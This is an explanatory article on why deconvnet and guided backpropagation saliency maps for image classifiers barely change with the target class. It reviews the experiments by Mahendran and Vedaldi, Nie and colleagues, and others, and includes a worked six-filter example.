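# Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the target class

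## How plain gradients, deconvnets and guided backpropagation send a signal back through a network

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Each score comes from a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and reading through them does not reveal which parts of the picture were responsible for it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that start from the score for one class and pass a signal back through the layers to the pixels. The result, called a saliency map, heatmap or attribution map, is the same size as the picture, and its large values should mark the pixels that mattered for the class.

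Three of the earliest such methods, all from 2013 and 2014, are the plain gradient, the deconvnet (deconvolutional network) and guided backpropagation. Their backward passes differ in one small operation, yet deconvnets and guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. In later experiments, these pictures hardly changed when the signal started from a different class.

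### The classifier and its logits

The networks here are convolutional neural networks. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists their main components as convolutional layers, nonlinear activations, pooling layers and fully connected layers.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values they cover and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the input resembles the filter. If an object moves across the image, the responses to it move across the feature map.

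The nonlinear activation is usually a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(y, 0) for an input y, so it keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with a positive y is active, and the others are off. Max-pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small window. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below. The last of these layers has one unit per class, whose output is the logit, the network's raw score for that class. A final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

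*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network typical of the period. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, followed by a ReLU, and then keeps the maximum of each 3 by 3 window. Four similar convolutional layers follow, then two fully connected layers and a softmax. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection.

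### From one logit back to the pixels

To make a map, one runs the picture forward through the network and keeps some records on the way. One then chooses a target class, puts a 1 at its logit and a 0 at all the others, and works back through the network layer by layer. The target class need not be the one with the highest logit, so one can make a "dog" map of a picture that the network classifies as a cat.

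In a fully connected layer, each lower unit receives the sum of the signals from the units above, each multiplied by its connecting weight. A convolutional layer works the same way, which amounts to convolving the signal with the flipped filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that these steps depend only on the weights, not on the image, because the layers are linear.

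Max-pooling and the ReLU need information from the forward pass. When a signal reaches a pooling window on the way back, it goes to the position that held the maximum, and the other positions get zero. The network therefore has to record where each maximum was, and these records are called pooling switches. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the unit had a positive input. Otherwise it becomes zero, because a slight change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. The record of which units had positive input is called the forward mask.

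With these rules, the backward pass is ordinary backpropagation and gives the derivative of the target logit with respect to each pixel value. Mahendran and Vedaldi call the masks and switches together the "bottleneck information" because they are all the backward pass receives from the image. The masks record only whether each ReLU was active, and the switches record only positions, so neither contains the strength of any response.

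### What the original papers wanted the pictures for

Zeiler and Fergus proposed the deconvnet to see which input patterns excite a given feature map in the middle of a network, not to explain classifications. They complained that without understanding why convolutional networks work, people can improve them only by trial and error. Their procedure keeps one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and then repeats three operations until it reaches the pixels. It unpools, using the switches to put each value back where the maximum was; rectifies, setting negative values to zero; and filters, using flipped versions of the trained filters. They included the rectification because forward feature maps are never negative after the ReLU, so they reasoned that a valid reconstruction should not be either.

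For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus searched the ImageNet validation pictures for the nine strongest activations and projected each one down to the pixels. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the feature map responded to grass in the background. The projections also helped with design, by showing that an earlier network's first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies with little in between, and that its second layer had aliasing artefacts. They reduced the first filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and their step from 4 pixels to 2, and classification improved. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still uses their pictures to illustrate low-level, mid-level and high-level features.

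The class came in with Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of a given picture by their influence on the score of a given class. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, where the score of class c for image I is

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

and the size of each weight in w_c gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular picture I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c with respect to the pixels, taken at I₀. The plain gradient map consists of these derivatives. For display, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value and kept the largest of the three colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

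They tested the expectation by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. The maps, plus a colour-based segmentation step, reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network whose training labels contained no locations. Still, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, note that the derivative identifies the changes that would make a picture more or less car-like to the network, rather than what in the picture supports classifying it as a car.

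Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) after the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network. The network had no max-pooling, so it had no pooling switches for the deconvnet to use. Guided backpropagation keeps the deconvnet's rectification and adds the forward mask from ordinary backpropagation. They suggested that this mask substitutes for the missing switches. They justified the rectification differently from Zeiler and Fergus, arguing that a negative signal belongs to a unit that lowers the activation under study, so blocking it leaves the units that raise the activation.

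To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 by 2 max-pooling to the network after training, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation did equally well with and without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged the methods by how the pictures looked and did not test whether a map belonged to one class more than to another.

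### The three ReLU rules

In the notation of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, R is the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and y is the input that the same ReLU had in the forward pass. The signal that continues downward is:

- Plain gradient: R if y is positive, otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet: max(R, 0), whatever the value of y.
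- Guided backpropagation: max(R, 0) if y is positive, otherwise 0.

The operation max(R, 0) is called backward rectification. The plain gradient uses only the forward mask, the deconvnet uses only backward rectification, and guided backpropagation uses both. Mahendran and Vedaldi call the plain gradient method SaliNet, and their DeSaliNet has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

The three methods differ only at the ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues showed this for the deconvnet by comparing it with the gradient layer by layer. At a convolutional layer, the deconvnet applies the same flipped filter as the derivative. At a max-pooling layer, its switches pick out the same position as the derivative does. At the ReLU, the derivative depends on the sign of the forward input, whereas the deconvnet uses the sign of the backward signal. (Some older networks also contain a contrast normalisation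 layer, which the deconvnet skips on the way back, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this has little effect.) Without ReLUs, all three maps would be identical. The linear argument above therefore doesn't distinguish the two modified methods from the gradient, which makes it hard to use as a justification for them.

Because the deconvnet's rule does not use the forward mask, the picture can influence the map only through the pooling switches and the activation at which the signal starts. Samek and colleagues point out that in a network without pooling, the deconvnet therefore shows average features and does not explain the individual picture. They add that backward rectification discards negative evidence, so no formula connects the values in the map to the score.

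Only the plain gradient is the derivative of the logit. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, calling what the other two methods compute an "imputed version" of a gradient. But for a network with a single hidden layer, a formula in Nie and colleagues implies that the guided backpropagation map is the exact derivative of a different function, the logit of the same network with all its negative output weights removed.

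Software makes it easy to replace the ReLU's backward rule, but also easy to make a mistake in doing so. According to the *Deconvolution* page of its documentation, Captum, a library of attribution methods, replaces the rule only for ReLUs that the network's code defines as modules. If the code calls the ReLU as a plain function, the rule is not replaced, and the user gets an ordinary gradient labelled as a deconvolution result.

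### A network with six filters

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the effect of the rules. The picture has two pixels, with values 2 and 1. The network has six hidden units, each with a ReLU, and two classes, A and B. It has no biases or pooling. Multiplying the picture by the six filters gives forward inputs y of 2, 2, 1, 1, −2 and −1, so the first four units are active and the last two are off. Logit A has weights 3, −1, 1, −2, 2 and −1, which gives 6 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 3. Logit B has weights −3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and 2, which gives −6 + 4 + 1 + 0 = −1.

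With one hidden layer, the signal R that arrives at each ReLU is the weight from that unit to the target logit. The table gives R for each unit and the signal each rule lets through.

| Filter | y | A: R | A: plain | A: deconvnet | A: guided | B: R | B: plain | B: deconvnet | B: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
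| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last step multiplies each signal by its filter and adds up the results. For class A, guided backpropagation gives 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). The deconvnet also includes the fifth unit, although it was off, and gives 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (1, 1). The other maps follow the same way. The cosine in the next table measures how closely two maps agree in direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

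| Rule | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 1) | −0.95 |
| Deconvnet | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.99 |

The plain gradient maps are nearly opposite, as they should be, because the two classes depend on the pixels in nearly opposite ways. Raising the first pixel raises logit A and lowers logit B. The guided maps point in almost the same direction as each other, and both are close to the picture itself. The map for B is exactly (2, 1), and the map for A has a cosine of 0.99 with it.

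The forward mask removes every filter that did not match the picture, and backward rectification removes every negative weight. This leaves a sum of matching filters with positive coefficients, which in a network like this one can never point away from the picture. The class still sets the coefficients, but it cannot make any of them negative, so it has little effect on the map. Nie and colleagues later formalized this intuition by proving that guided backpropagation in a random network with enough filters approximately returns the input.

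The deconvnet maps in the example, by contrast, do not depend on the picture, because the network has no pooling and therefore no switches. Any other two pixel values would give the same maps, (1, 1) and (2, −1). Samek and colleagues describe this situation.

Another way to see what rectification does is to ask what would lower logit A, by starting the backward pass with −1 instead of 1. The plain gradient map flips its sign and becomes (−2, 1). The guided map becomes (1, 2), which is again positive everywhere. The deconvnet map is (1, 1), the same as before, so the deconvnet gives one picture for what raises A and for what lowers it. (That the two agree exactly is a coincidence of these weights.)

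The weights in this example were chosen to show the effect, so the example does not prove anything about networks in general. Even with these weights, the effect disappears for a picture with values −2 and −1. The last two units are then active and the first four are off, and the guided maps for A and B are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are at right angles. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave as this one does on the first picture or on the second.

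### Why a map should depend on the class

Class sensitivity is how much a map changes when the target class changes but the image and the network stay the same. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) measures it by taking the maps for an image's first two classes, ranking the pixels in each map by absolute strength, and computing the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means the choice of class barely changed the ranking.

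The maps for two similar breeds of dog can legitimately look alike, because both logits may well depend on the same ears and muzzle. But a map meant to explain "cat" should differ from the map for "dog", particularly if the picture contains both animals. If the two maps are the same, neither explains why one logit is higher than the other, though they might still be useful for finding the main object in the picture.

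This was less of a concern for Zeiler and Fergus, who started from feature maps and wanted to know what activated them. It became a bigger concern when people started from a logit and read the result as an explanation, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues did in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They described guided backpropagation as giving the sharpest view of the features important for classification. They also compared guided maps from four networks and observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused features "contributing to the final classification results". If guided maps mostly reproduce the input image, that sharpness may have little to do with how the networks classify.

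Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* still lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution as methods for finding out how much each input contributes to a model's output. In medicine, *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses guided backpropagation to interpret the logit for a chosen class in recordings from patients with a heart-rhythm disorder. A doctor reading such a map presumably assumes it is about that class.

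*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that researchers now also use attributions to find and correct spurious behaviour in vision models and to steer the output of language models, so misleading modified gradients can make procedures that rely on them fail. Suppose a sofa appears in most of the training photographs of cats and becomes a false cue for "cat". Someone who wants to remove that cue needs to know that the sofa raised the logit for "cat", and a map that highlights the sofa for every class provides no evidence of that.

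## Experiments that change the target class and compare the maps

The direct way to measure class sensitivity is to run a picture through a network once and then repeat the backward pass from different units. The forward mask and the pooling switches stay the same, so any difference between the maps must come from the choice of unit. Researchers published four main experiments of this kind between 2016 and 2020. In all four, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for every class, as did the deconvnet in the three that included it.

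Two experiments gave conflicting results for the plain gradient. In one, its maps also hardly changed with the target class, and in the other they changed greatly. If the plain gradient depended as little on the class as deconvnet and guided backpropagation do, backward rectification could not be the cause, because the plain gradient does not use it.

### Swapping the unit in AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked whether a deconvnet visualisation characterises the unit from which the signal starts. Zeiler and Fergus had chosen the images that most excited a feature map, which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw as a complication. Such images are already typical of the feature map before any backward pass, so a projection that merely reproduced them would also look informative.

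Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same picture of a house throughout and changed only the starting signal. They tested three signals in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. The first had a 1 at the most active unit and 0 elsewhere. The second had the 1 at a different unit, picked at random from those that gave a non-empty map. The third had random positive numbers at all units. They started from the last pooling layer and from the logits, and used all three ReLU rules.

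The maps barely differed, especially when the signal started from the logits. The random mixture does not single out any class, yet its guided map looks like the map for the top class. This is strong evidence that the guided map does not explain the top class.

For the plain gradient, the mixture is weaker evidence. The gradient's backward pass is linear, so the map for a mixture of logits is the same mixture of the maps for the single logits. What these maps share adds up and their differences tend to cancel, so a mixture of 1,000 logits could resemble the shared part even if the maps for single classes differed a lot. Comparing the top unit with one random unit avoids this problem, and Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change in the plain gradient map in that comparison too.

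Simonyan and colleagues had used plain gradient maps to find objects, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's result also affects how to interpret that localisation test. They agree that plain gradient and guided maps emphasise the foreground object, but they found that the maps emphasise whatever object the network has detected, regardless of which class unit is selected. They attribute this mainly to the masks and switches.

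They judged these results by eye. For print, they passed the maps through an S-shaped curve whose scale depended on the extreme pixel values. This makes faint maps readable but hides differences in overall strength, so a map from a barely relevant unit can look as strong as one from the top unit.

### Swapping the logit in VGG-16

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 on VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights. They took a picture of a tabby cat and made maps for the highest logit and for several others picked at random. The deconvnet and guided maps were almost the same for every logit. The deconvnet maps had an odd texture, while the guided maps were cleaner and left out some of the background. The plain gradient maps were very noisy and changed greatly from one logit to the next. The results were the same for pictures of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff, and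 broadly the same for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers.

To measure the change, they then picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, made a map for each logit and computed the L2 distance between the maps (the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixel values). In the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, and slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation. The plain gradient also had by far the largest distance in a VGG-16 with random weights.

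Nie and colleagues scale their maps so that no map has a length above 1. For two maps of length exactly 1, the L2 distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between them. It is 0 for identical maps, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. A method that returned fresh noise for every class would appear highly class-sensitive, because its maps would be unrelated and score about 1.41.

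Nie and colleagues prove that the plain gradient map of a simple random network with many filters is approximately Gaussian noise. The maps for different classes are far apart, which is correct in one sense, since the network's logits depend on the pixels in unrelated ways. But the network has learned nothing about the classes, so a large distance between maps cannot show that they highlight what is relevant to a class.

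Plain gradients of trained networks are noisy too, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) illustrates with a map for the class "gazelle". Some of the noise comes from the random weights a network starts with. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) compares the logit gradients of single ResNet-18 networks, each initialized differently, with the average over 50 such networks. The L2 distance between two class maps reflects both this noise and any real difference between the classes.

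Noise cannot explain the small distances for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, because independent noise would make them larger. The L2 experiment is therefore better evidence that these two methods are insensitive to the class than that the plain gradient is usefully sensitive to it.

Nie and colleagues also changed the predicted class using the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered picture still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same, even though the predicted class and the states of the ReLUs in the intermediate layers had changed.

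The guided map looks the same for "panda" and "busby", which is evidence against the idea that it explains the prediction. The change in the plain gradient map is harder to interpret because the new map has both a different target class and a different forward mask, and the mask alone can alter a gradient. Making a "panda" map of the altered picture as well could separate the two effects. If it resembled the original "panda" map, the change would be due to the class.

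### Rank correlation and structural similarity

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, chose classes that should give very different maps. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures, one per class, and for each one compared the maps for the classes that VGG-16 predicted as most and least likely. In one example, these were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider". They measured similarity by Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel values of the two maps.

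They made maps at several layers inside the network as well as at the pixels. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer, so its maps for different target classes were already nearly identical before the last steps down to the pixels.

For the plain gradient, the score depends on how one combines the three colour channels into one number per pixel. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two methods, taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and adding the three signed values. When they added the values, the maps for the two classes were negatively correlated, meaning that a change to the pixels that raises one logit tends to lower the other. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the summing, which preserves signs, and think they reflect opposite relationships that the network has learned.

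They consider a correlation of 0 ideal, reasoning that the least likely class is not in the picture, so its map should be uninformative. This ideal may not be right for signed maps.

 The least likely class is the one that the features in the picture count against most, so a negative correlation is what one would expect from an accurate method. The starting point of the backward pass could also contribute. Rebuffi and colleagues describe their framework with the training loss at the end of the network, and the derivative of a log-probability is

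∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

where S_c is the logit of class c and p_k is the probability of class k. If the network is confident that the picture shows a corgi, the "spider" map is roughly the spider gradient minus the corgi gradient. It then contains the corgi map with its sign reversed, whatever the network has learned about spiders. A signal that starts from the logit itself avoids this.

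Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared the map for the true class with the map for another class chosen at random on 200 validation images. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. They tested a broad set of modified backpropagation methods, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn.

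Methods whose backward signals end up in nearly the same direction from any starting point had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet belong to the first group, according to measurements by Sixt and colleagues.

Even 0.4 to 0.8 is fairly high for maps of unrelated classes. One method in the lower group is a form of LRP that, in a network like VGG-16, equals the plain gradient multiplied by the pixel values. Both of its maps are therefore multiplied by the same image, which makes them more alike. Large flat areas can also match in both maps and raise the score. *Playing the Network Backward* repeats a related warning that similarity scores can stay deceptively high in tests that randomise a network's weights, because structure from the input survives.

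Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, that the maps from most modified backpropagation methods change little when the class label changes. The maps from their own method, which trains an approximate inverse of each layer, change strongly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the comparison with a random class as a standard metric called Random Logit, where lower similarity is better. It treats the metric as a check that a map is specific to its target, not as a measure of whether the map is faithful to the network. That seems right, since pure noise would also get a low score.

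### Does the plain gradient change with the class?

Nie and colleagues say their findings confirm earlier observations that the plain gradient is very sensitive to the class, and they cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among the sources. But Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the opposite. Rebuffi and colleagues, including Vedaldi, describe Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 result as covering all three methods.

The panda experiment provides evidence that does not depend on how anyone compares maps. If the plain gradients of all logits were the same, a small change to the picture would move all logits by about the same amount, and their order would not change. Yet a tiny change computed from the gradient was enough to put "busby" above "panda". To a first approximation, the change in the gap between two logits is

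(∇S_busby − ∇S_panda) · δ

where δ is the change to the picture. For a tiny δ to close the gap, the two gradients must differ considerably. Pixel by pixel, then, the plain gradient does depend on the class.

Other measurements give similar results. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, shows maps from seven methods for several target classes of one picture, with the rank correlation between each map and the one for the true class. It reports that the maps respond little to the class, except those from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The negative correlations reported by Rebuffi and colleagues also show a clear dependence on the class, though the reservation about the training loss applies.

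Mahendran and Vedaldi may nevertheless have described correctly what they saw, because two plain gradient maps can differ at almost every pixel and still look alike. One reason is how signs are handled. To show how much this can matter, the table compares the maps for classes A and B of the six-filter network from the previous section, first with signs and then with absolute values.

| Rule | Cosine with signs | Cosine of absolute values |
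|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deconvnet | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without signs, the two plain gradient maps are nearly the same, and little distinguishes the plain gradient from guided backpropagation. Taking absolute values can never lower the size of a cosine, so it always makes maps look at least as related as before. (The effect is extreme here because the maps have only two pixels.)

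The other reason is that people see regions more easily than single pixels. Suppose an object fills a quarter of a picture, and the plain gradient for every class is typically four times as strong on the object as on the background. Suppose the values are otherwise normally distributed noise, independent between classes. The signed maps for two classes then have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.38, because both maps are stronger on the object. Averaging the absolute values over blocks of 10 by 10 pixels that lie wholly inside or outside the object raises the correlation to about 0.98. An observer who looks at the bright region would therefore call the maps the same, even though a comparison of single pixels would make them seem completely different.

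This fits with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who say that the plain gradient gives a fuzzy map concentrated on the foreground object whichever unit one selects. It would also be compatible with the large L2 distances that Nie and colleagues measured, since L2 distance compares maps pixel by pixel.

Judging the maps by eye does not fully explain the disagreement, because Nie and colleagues also did this and saw large changes. The two groups used different networks, pictures and ways of scaling the maps for display, and any of these could have contributed. The starting layer may also matter, but it cannot explain the disagreement alone, because Nie and colleagues started from the logits, where Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the least change.

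The plain gradient's pixel values seem to depend strongly on the class, while the region where they are large may depend on it much less. Checking the second part would require blurring the absolute plain gradient maps for different classes and comparing them on the same network and images. In guided backpropagation maps, by contrast, even the fine detail barely changes with the class.

### A test with two objects in one picture

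Most ImageNet pictures show a single kind of object, which limits what these experiments can reveal. Sixt and colleagues suggest this is one reason few people noticed the problem. If a picture contains only a dog, a map that highlights the dog looks right for the class "dog" even if the method would highlight it for every class.

Single-object pictures can also make a sound method appear to fail. A dog's pixels may lower the logit for "volcano", so a plain gradient map that shows absolute values could correctly highlight the dog when the target is "volcano". This explanation does not apply to guided backpropagation, because its rectification is supposed to remove whatever lowers the target logit. In a picture with two objects, such as a dog and a cat, it is clearer what each map should highlight, because each class has its own place in the picture.

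Sixt and colleagues used one form of LRP on VGG-16 to make maps of the same picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to values between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which is based on absolute differences between pixels, was only 0.000371. This is a single example with a different method, but the same design would suit guided backpropagation and the deconvnet.

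A full experiment would need many pictures in which the network recognises both objects. The "difficult" part of the PASCAL VOC photographs, which Rebuffi and colleagues use for another purpose, would be suitable. In each of these photographs, the target object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one object of another class is present. Before making any maps, one should cover each object in turn and check that covering the dog lowers the "dog" score more than the "cat" score, and that covering the cat does the reverse. Otherwise both scores might depend on the same background, in which case similar maps would be correct.

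One would then make a map for each class and measure what share of its total strength lies on the dog. The quantity of interest is

D = (share on the dog in the "dog" map) − (share on the dog in the "cat" map)

A method that puts 80% of its map's strength on the dog for "dog" and 30% for "cat" has a D of 0.5. If it puts 60% on the dog for both classes, D is 0, however sharp and well placed the maps are. If it returns noise, the share on the dog is about the same in both maps, so D is close to 0. D therefore avoids the main fault of L2 distance, rank correlation and SSIM, which is that noise can look like class sensitivity.

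The plain gradient should serve as a control, with the same pictures, scaling, treatment of colour channels and other steps. It would be best to compute D twice for the control, once from the gradient's absolute values and once from the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. The sign of a raw gradient only shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the logit. Multiplying by the pixel value shows whether the pixel adds to the logit or subtracts from it, relative to a pixel value of zero. If D were clearly positive for the control and close to 0 for guided backpropagation, the loss of class information would have to come from backward rectification, the only difference between the two methods. If D were close to 0 for both, the test could not distinguish them.

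The choice of classes also affects how much similarity one should accept. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compare the maps for a network's two most likely classes, which are often closely related. They count how many of the strongest 5% of pixels the two maps share, and a method passes if the typical overlap is significantly below half. They tested five class activation map methods, which highlight regions using the activations of a late convolutional layer, on four convolutional networks and two datasets, and most of the methods failed.

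Methods without backward rectification can therefore be class-insensitive too, although Williamson and colleagues expect maps for "terrier" and "poodle" to differ less than maps for "airplane" and "barbell". As with the other measures, noise would easily pass their test, because two random maps would share only about 5% of their strongest pixels.

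## Experiments that separate the target from the stored masks and switches

If the choice of class hardly affects a guided backpropagation or deconvnet map, most of what appears in the map must come from somewhere else. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the map as a function of two inputs,

map = φ†(e, r)

where φ† is the reversed network with its fixed weights, e is the signal that starts the backward pass (usually a 1 at the chosen unit) and r is the bottleneck information, meaning the forward masks and pooling switches from this particular picture. Swapping the target unit changes e and leaves r alone, which had little effect. The experiments here vary r, or the way the backward pass uses it.

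The inputs r and e differ enormously in size. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 13.5 million ReLU units, and their masks take one bit per unit. The switches add about 3 million bits, at two bits for each pooling window. The picture has only 1.2 million bits, and choosing one class out of 1,000 takes 10 bits. These counts overstate the information in r, because neighbouring units and layers largely repeat one another, but r is still easily large enough to hold a copy of the picture, while e can hold almost none of it.

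Zeiler and Fergus knew that the switches are "peculiar to a given input image" and that a projection therefore resembles a piece of that image. They saw this as an advantage, reasoning that because the network is trained to tell classes apart, its projections would show which parts of the image are discriminative. That doesn't follow if r determines most of the map whichever unit one selects. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that methods that build a picture for a unit from random noise avoid this problem, because their initial r comes from noise instead of a photograph and then changes at every step.

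### Eight ways to run the network backward

Mahendran and Vedaldi varied how the backward pass handles max-pooling and ReLU layers. At a max-pooling layer, they either used the switches or put each value at the centre of its window, which needs no record. At a ReLU, they applied the forward mask, backward rectification, both or neither. The table lists which records each of the eight combinations uses.

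| ReLU rule | With switches | Values put at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and rectification | Masks and switches (guided backpropagation) | Masks |
| Rectification only | Switches (deconvnet) | None |
| Mask only | Masks and switches (plain gradient) | Masks |
| Neither | Switches | None |

They ran all eight combinations on an image of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer, and compared the maps by eye. None of the four combinations without backward rectification recovered the object's edges. The masks made the maps much sharper. The switches mattered least, since placing values at the centre of each pooling window instead made the maps only slightly less clear. The map made with the mask and rectification but no switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's, which used switches.

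Backward rectification, the most important of the three for edges, is not part of r. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient use the same records, but only guided backpropagation produces the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain this by polarity. A filter that responds to a dark-to-light edge has a positive output in the forward pass. A positive backward signal through that filter reproduces the edge as dark-to-light, and a negative one reverses it to light-to-dark.

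A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 active units respond to the same piece of edge, and their backward signals are +1 or −1 at random. The plain gradient adds them all up and typically gets about 10 or −10, with a sign that varies from place to place. Rectification leaves about 50 positive signals, so the sum is 50, give or take 5, and the edge is always the right way round. Choosing another class reshuffles the signs, but the rectified sum stays near 50. (Real signals are not random in this way, so this only illustrates the mechanism.)

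The comparison has weaknesses. It used a unit in a convolutional layer, not a logit. Such a unit covers only part of the picture, so the network's architecture causes some of the empty background in its map. Even within that part, the signal fades towards the sides, and brightening the map reveals it there. The deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those of Zeiler and Fergus, possibly because Zeiler and Fergus used a custom version of AlexNet that Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar contrast when they started from the logits. Guided backpropagation kept the edges and suppressed the background, while the deconvnet responded almost uniformly across the picture.

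### Backward passes without pooling

Two of the eight combinations use no records. A deconvnet also uses none when the network has no pooling layers, so its map does not depend on the picture, as in the six-filter network from the first section. Samek and colleagues showed this with a network without pooling they had trained on handwritten digits. When a digit was slightly rotated, the map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changed with it, but the deconvnet map did not.

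Such a map depends on the class and not on the picture, which is the opposite of the fault in the swapping experiments. Adding pooling gives the deconvnet information about the picture, and Nie and colleagues later proved that in a random network this makes it behave approximately like guided backpropagation.

Springenberg and colleagues found that a deconvnet without switches gave clear patterns for the first three layers of their network but failed higher up. They explain that a filter in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reproduce. A higher unit responds to many different patterns, so the backward pass needs information from an input image to select one.

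Guided backpropagation gets that information from the masks, so it doesn't need switches. This agrees with the trilobite comparison. A mask covers a grid of units, so it also records roughly where each filter responded, which is presumably why it can replace the switches.

### How much of the picture the records contain

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the information in r by adapting a method from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). The original method trains a second network to reconstruct a picture from the activations in one layer of a classifier. Training minimises the squared error, so if several pictures could have produced the same activations, the second network learns to output their average, which is blurred where the pictures differ.

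Mahendran and Vedaldi gave their inverse networks masks, switches or both in addition to the classifier's output. Switches alone gave a 36% lower L2 reconstruction error on validation images than masks alone. With both, the error was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone.

These figures are relative, so they don't show how good any of the reconstructions were. To test switches on their own, De La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues, in *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, trained a decoder on 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet pictures and set the weights between encoder and decoder to zero, so that only the switch positions reached the decoder. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the root mean square error was 0.146 with eight filters per layer and 0.072 in the largest network. With few filters, the edges were still good but the colours became dull.

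The encoders in these two cases had random weights. Pretraining the encoder to classify pictures made the reconstruction slightly worse in five of the six networks tested. The switches can therefore carry a recognisable picture even if the network has learned nothing about classes.

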